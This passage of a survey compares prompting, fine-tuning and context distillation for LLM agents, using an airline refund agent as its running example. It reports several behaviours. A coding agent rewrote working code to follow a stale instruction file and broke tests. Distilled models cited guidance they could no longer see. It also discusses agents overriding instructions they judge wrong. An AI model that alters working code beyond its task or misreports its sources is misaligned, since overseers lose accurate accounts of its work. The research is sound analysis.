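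The small advantage from alternating is less certain than the large gap between RL and GEPA. Tiwari and colleagues compared several settings on CodeIO's held-out questions and adopted the best, which probably inflates the CodeIO result. With GEPA's original settings, alternating came within 0.2 points of RL alone. Unlike RL alone, alternating also had help from a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which wrote the prompt revisions.

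Alternating used 18% to 48% more attempts per step than RL, but it matched RL's best score in fewer steps. To reach that score, it needed about half as many attempts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and 16% fewer on mathematics.

The alternating model's performance also came to depend on its new prompt. With the original prompt, it scored 11.6% on HoVer-hard, lower than the model trained with RL alone. A developer who chooses this method has to keep the new prompt and keep paying for its tokens.

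None of these experiments used SFT. According to Tiwari and colleagues, an earlier method, BetterTogether, alternated SFT with prompt optimisation, but its optimisers couldn't learn from written feedback.

### When the model changes too

Some results tables put prompted and fine-tuned agents side by side but use a different model for each. Zhai, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *HyperAgent*, which describes a scaffold that maps which tools supply the inputs that others need. They tested it on AppWorld, where each scenario comes in three versions and counts as complete only if the agent completes all three. These are some of their results on the normal test set of 168 tasks:

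| Method | Model | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference solutions | Qwen2.5-32B | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| SFT on the model's own successful runs | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| The same, repeated over several rounds | Qwen2.5-32B | 58.3% | 36.8% |
| Best RL method | Qwen2.5-32B | 71.3% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary ReAct prompting | GPT-4o | 48.8% | 32.1% |
| HyperAgent | GPT-4o | 67.1% | 55.9% |

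The table can't show whether prompting or training works better, because it has no score for an untrained Qwen2.5-32B or a trained GPT-4o. HyperAgent also changes much more than the instructions, since it searches a map of the tools and checks each part of the task.

The figures also seem to contain a mistake. One table lists PlanExec, another prompting method, as completing 63.1% of tasks and 52.6% of scenarios. In a second table, those are HyperAgent's scores with GPT-4o, and PlanExec completes only 44.6% of tasks. So it isn't clear whether HyperAgent's score should be 67.1% or 63.1%.

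The rows for Qwen2.5-32B are more useful because they share a model. After SFT, the model completed between 6% and 58% of the tasks, depending on the training trajectories, so the choice of trajectories could determine whether SFT beats prompting. The model learned far more from its own successful runs than from the benchmark's reference solutions. This fits the idea that a model learns best from behaviour it can carry out itself, although these results don't test that explanation.

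*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) compared a small trained model with larger prompted ones. The system translates a planning problem from ordinary language into a formal version that planning software can solve. If the software can't produce a valid plan, an orchestrator picks one of 21 repair routines and the system tries again.

To make training data, GPT-5-mini acted as the orchestrator, and a program checked the final plans. Mangannavar and colleagues kept about 200 successful runs, expanded them by rewording the problems and renaming objects, and then filtered the results. From these runs they took 12,000–15,000 individual decisions and trained Llama-3-8B to choose the next routine. They call the finished system HALO. Its success rates were:

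| Problems | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Natural Plan (meetings, calendars and trips) | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Classical planning puzzles | 93.0% | 93.0% (on a subset) | 95.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter model beat its own teacher by 37 points on Natural Plan. Removing the teacher's failures from the training data probably helped. But HALO also had three hand-written rules that the prompted models didn't have, such as always calling the syntax-repair routine after a syntax error. These rules determined about a third of its decisions. We can't tell how much of the gain came from SFT without results for GPT-5-mini with the rules, or for Llama-3-8B with the rules and a good prompt.

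HALO shows that training can make a small model good enough to replace a large one for a narrow job. The decision was unusually simple, though, because the model only had to choose from a list of 21 options, and software checked the final result. When Mangannavar and colleagues trained on seven of the 11 problem types and tested on the other four, success was about 5 to 8 points lower than on familiar types.

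### Changing an agent's habits

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried both prompting and SFT on one model, Gemma 4 12B. They studied how agents work, not whether they succeed. They sorted agents' behaviour into 23 habits, such as when the agent asks questions or how fully it cites sources, and used a language model to judge which form of each habit appeared in a trajectory.

For prompting, they took the form of each habit that Gemma showed least and added an instruction to adopt it. On average, the requested behaviour went from 3.3% of judgements to 21.5%, but the results varied enormously:

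| Requested behaviour | Before | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Use decorative symbols throughout | 3.2% | 96.5% |
| Ask questions both before and after the first answer | 6.1% | 61.6% |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.7% | 28.3% |
| Give sources for every important claim | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Leave out anything that depends on missing information | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Leave the main question undecided | 1.3% | 0.4% |

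Three habits account for more than half of the total change, and the median rise was only 8 points. Some requests couldn't be met in every conversation, because an agent can't search after its first answer if the simulated user is satisfied and leaves. Still, the larger Gemma 4 31B responded strongly to mostly the same instructions, so some habits seem easier to change by prompting than others.

For training, Song and colleagues tried to make Gemma behave more like Claude Opus 5. They used SFT on 258 Opus trajectories, three for each of 86 everyday tasks. Separately, they used DPO to train Gemma to prefer Opus's trajectories to its own. They then ran each trained model three times on 17 new tasks and measured its similarity to Opus:

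similarity = 1 − average over the 23 habits of ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are how often the two models show form k of a habit. Identical models would score 1. Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after SFT and 0.607 after DPO. Neither change was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that instructions change habits better than SFT does, because each prompt targeted one behaviour that Gemma rarely showed, while the training had to shift 23 habits towards Opus's. A fairer test would be to put a description of Opus's habits in Gemma's prompt and measure Gemma's similarity to Opus on the same 17 tasks.

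This SFT run probably closed less than a tenth of the original gap to Opus, since its 95% interval extends from 0.041 further away to 0.029 closer. A longer run might have worked, because this one updated a small LoRA adapter only 27 times, with a single random seed, while HALO's training would have taken more than 2,000 updates. With so few test tasks, the evaluation could also have missed changes in individual habits, especially since SFT moved Gemma closer to Opus on 10 habits and further away on 12.

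### When training pays for itself

If prompting and training give equally good results, the choice may come down to cost. As an illustration, suppose training lets the airline remove 5,000 tokens of instructions from its prompt, which is the aim of context distillation. The number of calls needed to recover the cost is

calls = training cost / (tokens removed × price per token)

At $0.50 per million input tokens, the shorter prompt saves $0.0025 per call. A $500 training run would pay for itself after 200,000 calls, or 20,000 conversations if the agent calls the model ten times per conversation.

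The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the provider charges only a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed, the airline needs 2 million calls to recover the cost of training. Training also saves less when the prompt it replaces is shorter. In Faisal and colleagues' tests, GEPA's prompts added about 700 tokens, so at full price the airline would need about 1.4 million calls. If serving the trained model costs an extra $0.0025 per call, training never pays for itself. The airline would also have to pay again each time a new fare policy or base model required retraining.

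Training can pay off much sooner when it lets a developer use a smaller model. Mangannavar and colleagues trained HALO's orchestrator in about six hours on eight GPUs, which would cost about $96 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. They estimate that running it costs $0.004 per task, compared with about $0.06 for Gemini 3 Flash on PlanBench. At those prices, the training would pay for itself after about 1,700 tasks, excluding the cost of collecting and filtering GPT-5-mini's runs. Gemini 3 Flash still solved 3% more of the PlanBench problems.

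## Can the benefit of a prompt be trained into the model?

Training can let the airline delete thousands of tokens of instructions, but this only makes sense if the agent works as well without them, which is the goal of context distillation.

### How context distillation works

The model that sees the prompt is the teacher, and the one that learns to do without it is the student. They usually start with the same weights, so any difference between their outputs comes from the prompt. Training changes the student's weights to narrow that difference. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, give the standard objective, which in this notation is to minimise

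KL( π_θ(y | x, c) ‖ π_θ′(y | x) )

where c is the prompt, x is the request, y is the response, θ is the teacher's fixed weights and θ′ is the student's. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

This is the average log ratio of an output's probability under P to its probability under Q, taken over outputs sampled from P. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

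Suppose the agent has just looked up the uninsured economy booking. With the fare rules in its prompt, the teacher has a 95% chance of declining the refund and a 5% chance of cancelling the booking. Without the rules, the student has a 40% chance of declining and a 60% chance of cancelling. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.60), or about 0.70. If training raises the student's chance of declining to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

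The developer needs example requests for this but not correct answers, because the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher misapplies a rule, the student learns the mistake.

### The teacher's runs or the student's own

In standard context distillation, the teacher writes the responses and the student learns to reproduce them. As with other imitation, the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Alternatively, the student can write the response without the prompt, while the teacher, which has the prompt, supplies a probability for each possible next token. If the student mistypes a reservation number and retrieves the wrong record, the teacher's probabilities show how to proceed. RL also uses the model's own runs, but Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that RL's reward is sparse, while distillation gives a dense signal.

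In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) call their version of this OPCD. They also reverse the divergence to KL(student ‖ teacher), which averages over what the student would do. In the refund example, the reversed divergence starts at 1.14 instead of 0.70, because the student often cancels and the teacher almost never would.

They distilled two kinds of prompt. For medical questions and detecting harmful posts, they used system prompts. For mathematics and a box-pushing game called Sokoban, they used notes that a model had written about earlier problems.

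| Test | Model | No prompt | Prompt | Distilled from teacher's runs | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Harmful posts | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

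Both kinds of distillation did better than leaving the text in the prompt. One reason is that the students practised on training problems the prompted model never saw. For mathematics and games, Ye and colleagues also saved a version of the student every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which inflates its score. OPCD's lead over ordinary distillation is often small (three games out of 128 on Sokoban). OPCD changes both the runs and the direction of the divergence, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

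It was important to keep the teacher fixed. When the teacher's weights changed along with the student's, the Sokoban score was only 18.8%.

### Notes that a smaller model could not use

Ye and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B write notes on mathematics problems it had attempted. Adding these notes to the prompts of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B made the smaller models less accurate. But distillation made them more accurate when Qwen3-8B was the teacher and had the notes in its own prompt.

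So a small model may benefit from advice that it can't use directly. But the small models also learned from a stronger model, which might have helped them even without the notes. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare these results with distillation from the same teacher without the notes.

The form of the notes mattered even for Qwen3-8B. Putting its full past solutions in the prompt lowered its accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while short lessons drawn from them raised it to 77.4%.

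### Distilling answers can damage reasoning

Distillation can make reasoning models worse if the teacher's prompt contains too much help. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, gave the teacher a full solution to each mathematics problem. All five students' average scores across three competitions fell, by 0.8 to 6.4 points, with Qwen3-1.7B falling the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage.

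Training with a larger teacher that didn't have the solutions raised Qwen3-1.7B's score to 39.2%, but training with the same teacher given the solutions lowered it to 35.0%. A teacher that has the solution rarely needs to reconsider, so it assigns a low probability to words like "wait" when the student writes them. The students learned to check and backtrack less. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) similarly found that richer context makes a teacher's reasoning shorter and more confident.

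Qwen3-8B improved when Ye and colleagues distilled general notes into it with thinking mode on. A refund policy is more like those notes than like a worked solution, because the agent still has to apply it to each booking.

### Policies with nested conditions

The airline's refund rule chains together conditions about when the customer booked, who cancelled, the fare class, and the insurance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, found that such rules are especially hard to train into a model. They replaced each policy with a short identifier and fine-tuned models with SFT on 1,000 to 30,000 correct trajectories. The method needed a lot of data, and Qwen2.5-32B's performance fell by up to 46% when conditions were nested three levels deep instead of one.

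They got better results by first training the model on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it, and simulated cases whose outcomes depended on the difficult conditions. With few trajectories, this raised Qwen3-32B's performance by more than 40%. It also shortened the prompt by up to 97.3%.

Nested rules are also hard to follow from a prompt. With the policy in its prompt, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 83% of tasks under the simplest policies and 11% under the most complex. A teacher that fails this often would pass on many mistakes, so training on trajectories known to be correct is safer for policies like these.

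### Taking skills away during training

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, use RL and gradually remove skills from the prompt. On ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, the model starts with six skill files, then has at most three, then none. Every ten steps, software tests the model on relevant tasks with and without the skills, drops files that don't help, and keeps the most useful ones up to the limit. With N files and S stages, the limit at stage s is

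N × (S − s) / (S − 1), rounded up.

When Lu and colleagues instead kept all the skills until training ended and then removed them, success fell by about 12 points, whereas it rose by 1.6 points with the gradual schedule.

After SKILL0 training, the Qwen2.5-VL-3B agent completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skills in its prompt. A similar agent trained without skills completed 78.2%, and SkillRL, which leaves skills in the prompt, completed 82.4%. Lu and colleagues ran SkillRL without two of its usual components, which may have weakened it. With the 7B model, SKILL0 and SkillRL both completed about 90%.

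SKILL0 used 380 tokens per step and SkillRL used 2,210, but some of that saving came from turning the agent's history into compact images. Agents trained without skills used 1,020 tokens per step with a text history and 380 with images, so the images account for roughly a third of the saving. WebShop gives a fairer estimate because Lu and colleagues tested the same trained 7B model there with and without the skills. Without them, the model's input fell from 890 tokens per step to 460, and it completed 74.2% of tasks, compared with 71.9% with them, a difference of three tasks.

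Liu, He and colleagues (2026) later reported a less favourable result for SKILL0 in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on ALFWorld, where SKILL0 reached 81.0% in 19 hours and ordinary RL without any skills reached 92.0% in less than six. The experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, but it shows that a developer should try ordinary RL before building a schedule for removing skills.

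It is also hard to know when a model no longer needs a skill. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that a skill makes no difference if the model has learned it, but also if the model can't do the task even with the skill. They tested a published rule that discards skills with no measured benefit, using one test task per skill. Among skills for tasks the models couldn't do with or without the skill, the rule discarded more than half. *SKILLC* (2026) objects that SKILL0 can measure whether a skill helps on average, but its training doesn't distinguish successes that depended on the skill from those that didn't.

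### Storing a skill as an adapter

*Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) trains a separate LoRA adapter for each skill. A model reads the skill document, invents requests that call for the skill, and writes responses that follow the document. The adapter then learns to produce those responses from the requests alone. Each adapter takes up about 24 megabytes, and the agent's software loads the right one for the task.

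They tested Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking off, on 210 software tasks covering 21 skills. It solved 65 with the adapters, 54 with the skill documents in the prompt, and 59 with neither. The adapters' 11-task lead over the documents could be chance. The documents also made this model slightly worse, unlike the expert-written skills in *SkillsBench*, so it isn't clear that the documents contained much worth learning.

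Another reason for doubt is that some of the benefit seems to come from the training in general rather than from the particular skill. On a subset of the tasks, the model solved 46.7% with the right adapter and 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar skill. Even that wrong adapter did as well as putting the correct document in the prompt.

### How much of the gain comes from the skill?

The table compares leaving a skill in the prompt with training it into the model. The last row covers plain SFT by Liu, He and colleagues. They ran the model with the skill in the prompt, kept the successful runs, deleted the skill from them, and trained the same model on what remained.

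| Method | Test | Model | Skill in prompt | Skill trained in | Tokens saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0 | WebShop | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1% | 66.4% | 48% |
| SKILL0 | WebShop | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.9% | 74.2% | 48% |
| Skill-to-LoRA | Software tasks | Qwen3.6-27B | 25.7% | 31.0% | 6.6% |
| SFT without the skill | ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-4B | 67.5% | 83.9% | Not reported |

In the SKILL0 rows, both tests used the same trained model. In the other two rows, the prompted model had no extra training, so the comparison also includes the benefit of the extra training.

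Liu, He and colleagues checked this with Qwen3.5-4B, which completed 39.4% of ALFWorld tasks before training. It completed 54.7% after training on 773 successful runs produced without the skill, and 82.5% after training on the same number of runs produced with the skill, which they then deleted. Using the skill produced better training data, just as a better prompt for Claude Opus had produced better training data for a student.

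### Does it work for skills the model hasn't trained on?

In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) examined 3.35 million real agent trajectories and found that the agent successfully loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of them. They took about 10,000 good runs that used general procedures, such as debugging or code review, and deleted the skills and all mention of loading them. They then trained two models on the actions the agent had taken after loading the skills.

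Claude Opus 4.8 judged how well the models continued 348 tasks without the skill. It preferred the trained Qwen3-8B to the original in 82.8% of cases, and in 82.2% of those where the skill had not appeared in the training data. The similar result on new skills is encouraging, but it may mean the model learned mostly from seeing thousands of tasks done well. Training on equally good runs that had never used a skill would test this. The evaluation also replayed recorded tool results for at most three rounds, so it can't show whether the agent would have finished more tasks.

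The training had a serious side effect. On tasks that needed a specialised skill, such as one containing private information, the rate at which Qwen3-8B loaded a skill fell from 50.0% to 13.2%. Liu, Ai and colleagues raised it to 52.6% by adding one run with its skills intact for every four runs without them, but the model's win rate fell to 75.9%. With this mixture, the judged quality of Qwen3-8B's work rose by 42.8% and that of Qwen2.5-72B by 7.3%. The larger gains in the paper's abstract, 54.4% and 24.8%, come from training without the mixture.

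An airline could follow the same division by training the model to look up a booking before acting and keeping its fare tables in a skill that the agent loads.

### Citing guidance that is no longer there

When a skill is deleted from a training example, the agent's references to it remain. In one run, the agent wrote that it needed to create a file "According to the task guidance". If the guidance is removed, SFT trains the student to cite a document it can't see. Liu, He and colleagues call this context misalignment.

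Such references appeared in 18–75% of the teachers' successful runs, depending on the model and benchmark. After SFT on all the weights, the students made them in 12–46% of test runs. Telling the teacher not to mention the skill made the problem worse, partly because the teacher began to mention that instruction instead.

These references didn't stop the students from completing tasks, but they make an agent's explanations unreliable. An airline employee who reads "according to the refund policy" in a trace would reasonably assume the agent had the current policy in its context.

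The proposed fix uses a small classifier to find the unsupported sentences, partly by checking how much less probable each one becomes when the skill is removed. Training then leaves those sentences out of the loss. This reduced the share of affected runs by 72.5–94.6% with no significant drop in success. On WebShop, the share fell from 46.0% to 3.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, even though only about 1% of the tokens were left out of the loss. Leaving out a similar number of random sentences instead resulted in a share of 49.4%.

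Further RL does not replace cleaning the data. After 60 updates, uncorrected models still made false references at 69–86% of their earlier rate, because the reward depended only on whether they completed the task.

### When the original prompt comes back

A student that has learned a prompt should do at least as well when it sees the prompt again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that it often does worse. They used on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, and in eight of them restoring the prompt clearly lowered performance. These are some of their results, with "harm" meaning the share of previously correct answers or won games that went wrong when the prompt returned:

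| Student and task | Without prompt | With prompt | Harm | With prompt, after fix | Harm, after fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% | 75.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 51.8% | 40.6% | 22.1% | 50.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake (a navigation game) | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% | 70.1% | 13.3% |
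| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics with thinking on | 61.7% | 61.6% | 15.9% | 62.0% | 14.3% |

The 41.2% is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because the models played with some randomness and could win a game once and lose it the next time with the same prompt. If Qwen3-4B's two attempts at FrozenLake had been completely unrelated, about 47% of its wins would have turned into losses. The 11-point fall in its win rate is better evidence.

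The medical result is more convincing because the model always chose its most probable next token. Llama-3.2-3B scored 73.2% with the prompt before distillation and 65.3% with the same prompt afterwards, so training had made it worse at using the text it was meant to learn.

The distillation objective explains how this can happen. It controls what the student does without the prompt but places no requirement on what it does with it. The fix, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

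KL( π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_θ(y | x, c) )

Within each update, the student's output distribution without the prompt stays fixed as a reference, so training pulls the output with the prompt towards it. This reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

The main exception was Qwen3-1.7B on FrozenLake, which still benefited from seeing the prompt. The fix removed all of that benefit, lowering the model's win rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%, below the 73.4% it had reached without the prompt before the fix. A model trained to answer as if the prompt weren't there might also ignore it when the airline restores it with new refund rules.

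## Which route holds up when conditions change?

Most of the experiments so far scored agents on fixed tasks with correct instructions. In real use, instructions can be wrong or out of date, and customers ask for things the training data didn't cover. An agent with a good average score may handle these cases badly.

### Good and bad versions of the same guidance

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with wrong guidance. Their benchmark, Box²-Bench, keeps the model and the task fixed and changes only the workflow, a list of steps in the prompt:

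| Condition | What the prompt adds to the task |
|---|---|
| No workflow | Nothing |
| Good | Eight useful steps |
| Partial | The first four useful steps |
| Mixed | The first four useful steps, then four misleading ones |
| Bad | Eight steps that lead to a wrong result |

One model wrote the workflows and another checked them. A bad workflow had to look sensible, with harmless first steps, a mistake at the fifth step and later steps that built on the mistake. For example, a bad workflow for an airline agent might begin by looking up the booking and later treat any insurance as covering any reason for cancelling.

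Four differences between scores S summarise the results:

- use = S(good) − S(none)
- bad = S(bad) − S(none)
- stop = S(partial) − S(good)
- switch = S(mixed) − S(partial)

The switch effect separates the harm of misleading steps from the mere lack of further guidance, because both prompts begin with the same four steps. These are the results in percentage points:

| Tasks | Model | Score with no workflow | Use | Bad | Stop | Switch |
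|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | +6.7 | −43.3 | −3.3 | −36.7 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7% | +3.3 | −10.0 | +3.3 | −10.0 |
| Mathematics | GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 0.0 | −40.0 | +3.3 | −26.7 |
| Software | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.0% | −6.7 | −10.0 | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| Software | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.7% | +10.0 | −13.3 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| Software | GLM 5.2 | 23.3% | 0.0 | −3.3 | −6.7 | +6.7 |
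| Web research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.7% | 0.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| Web research | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0% | +3.3 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Web research | GLM 5.2 | 13.3% | +3.3 | −3.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Business tools | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.4% | +5.9 | −8.8 | +4.5 | −7.3 |
| Business tools | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.3% | +13.7 | −12.0 | +0.6 | −13.2 |
| Business tools | GLM 5.2 | 45.6% | +16.8 | −2.3 | +0.5 | −8.7 |

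Good workflows helped in 8 of the 12 pairs, and bad ones hurt in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. In 10 pairs, misleading steps after a good start were worse than no further steps. Stopping halfway through a good workflow lowered scores by only 0.1 points on average, so the useful part was mostly at the beginning.

Each domain has only 30 tasks. In the first three domains, every gain from a good workflow is one to three tasks, and only the two largest losses in mathematics (13 and 12 problems) are convincing on their own. But 12 losses out of 12 is hard to attribute to chance, even though the three models received the same workflows.

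It is less clear that an agent should always resist instructions it thinks are wrong. A maths problem has the same right answer whatever workflow the agent is given, but an airline's refund rule applies even if the model thinks it is wrong. An agent that overrode every instruction it disagreed with might do well on Box²-Bench's bad workflows but cost the airline a lot of money.

Bad workflows hurt larger models more on 500 WebShop tasks. They lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 5.6 points, the 9B model's by 9.8 and the 27B model's by 11.4. The larger models also lost a larger share of their successes, so their higher starting scores don't fully explain the bigger drops.

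### Training a model to resist bad guidance

Wang and colleagues then tried to train this weakness away with SFT. They paired each task with a bad workflow and a correct solution, and trained the model to write the solution anyway. The loss was

L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(correct run | task, bad workflow)

After SFT, they trained the model further with RL, again using only bad workflows and rewarding success on the task.

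| Model and test | Training | No workflow | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | None | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| | SFT | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| | SFT, then RL | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | None | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| | SFT | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| | SFT, then RL | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

After SFT, bad workflows lowered Qwen3-4B's AIME score by 6.7 points instead of 20.0. But good workflows, which had raised the score by 13.3 points, now lowered it by 3.3. The model seems to have learned to rely less on workflows in general.

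That can happen because two models that treat workflows differently can have the same loss. Suppose one model checks each workflow and rejects the bad ones, while another ignores all workflows. If every training example contains a bad workflow, both models write the correct solution and have the same loss. They differ only when the workflow is good, so training can't favour the model that checks unless some examples include good workflows.

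RL training has the same gap because it also used only bad workflows. Even so, after RL, good workflows again produced a gain, of 6.7 points, while the loss from bad ones rose to 16.7 points, most of the way back to 20.0. But each of these changes amounts to three of the 30 problems, so RL may have done very little.

The WebShop results are more solid. With bad workflows, SFT almost doubled the number of tasks completed, from 77 to 151 out of 500. The gain from good workflows shrank from 10.4 to 2.8 points, but mostly because the model had become better at shopping without a workflow. Every training example showed a correct action, so some of the improvement probably came from practice at the task. Training a second model on the same actions with no workflow in the prompt would show how much.

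The AIME scores also hide variation between runs, because each one is a majority vote over eight answers. On one problem, the model had to count arrangements whose order divides 6, and the workflow changed "divides 6" to "equals 6" partway through. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers from each version of the model. The original got 1 right, the SFT version 8 and the RL version all 16. The estimated chance that eight runs all succeed (pass^8) is 0 for the original, less than 0.01% for the SFT version and 100% for the RL version. This was one problem, picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show that RL makes agents consistent.

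The training carried over only weakly to other kinds of bad information. In a memory test, the WebShop models answered 30 questions three times each, using a note that was sometimes false and an archive where they could check it. When the note was false, the original model got 9 of 90 answers right, the SFT version 13 and the RL version 12. All of these correct answers came from runs that had searched the archive.

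### When the instruction file is out of date

Guidance can also become outdated when a team changes its code but forgets to update the file that describes it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention, such as `print` for messages, while all the existing code used another, such as `logging`. They then had Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project.

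The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the two in 79 of 80 final replies, but in those runs it still followed the file 86.2% of the time. Codex mentioned it in only two replies. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu fixed most of this by adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each inconsistency.

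| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex's choices that followed the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

Their explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output as a defence against malicious text in web pages and files. This is plausible and fits the result, but an agent that simply does what the prompt says would behave the same way, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

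A bigger problem is that the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. A team that has decided to move from `print` to `logging` might write the new rule in its instruction file first, while most of the code still uses `print`. An agent following the same sentence would then keep the old convention. Like SFT on bad workflows, the sentence replaces one blanket policy with another, but a developer can read it, see what it will do and add an exception. In all 160 runs with the sentence, the agents also reported the conflicts they found, so someone can correct the file.

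Out-of-date instruction files seem fairly common. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories in which 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the web framework React, one of its skill files for agents continued to list version 18 for 13 days.

### Changing a rule in the prompt or in the weights

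Suppose the airline raises its compensation for delays from $50 to $75 per passenger. If the figure is in the prompt, someone edits it and the next conversation uses the new amount. The old figure may also appear in a skill or a worked example, but a text search will find it.

If the airline has trained the figure into the model, changing it requires new trajectories, another training run and new tests. Nobody can search the weights for leftover copies of the old figure, so only testing will reveal them. The airline could put the new figure in the prompt as a stopgap, but a model trained to work without its policy may ignore it. A model trained to resist bad workflows might also treat an unexpected new rule as a mistake.

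Frequent rule changes can also wipe out the savings from a shorter prompt. At the earlier break-even point of 20,000 conversations, an airline with 1,000 conversations a day would lose money on training if its rules changed more often than every 20 days.

That is another reason to put facts that change in the prompt and train only lasting habits into the model. None of these experiments tests that division directly. Researchers could test it by training one agent on a policy, giving another the same policy in its prompt, changing one rule, and counting how often each agent applies the old version.

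### What fine-tuning can take away

Retraining can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the new rule. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained two small Qwen models on software-repair trajectories, then tested them on software repair and on three other abilities: science questions (GPQA), multi-turn tool calling (BFCL) and writing programs (LiveCodeBench). The table shows the number of tasks solved:

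| Model | Training | SWE-bench (of 89) | GPQA (of 198) | BFCL (of 200) | LiveCodeBench (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| | SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| | SFT with a penalty for drifting | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
| | Turn-weighted SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 18 | 131 | 102 | 92 |
| | SFT | 31 | 127 | 48 | 82 |
| | SFT with a penalty for drifting | 16 | 133 | 83 | 87 |
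| | Turn-weighted SFT | 27 | 131 | 110 | 85 |

Ordinary SFT improved software repair but lowered the other six scores. The worst loss was in tool calling, where Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 102 tasks to 48, even though all the training data showed an agent calling tools. The model had apparently learned one set of tools and one format at the expense of others.

These scores are pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. They therefore overstate the reliability of an agent that succeeds only sometimes, and the models could have become less consistent without a drop in these scores.

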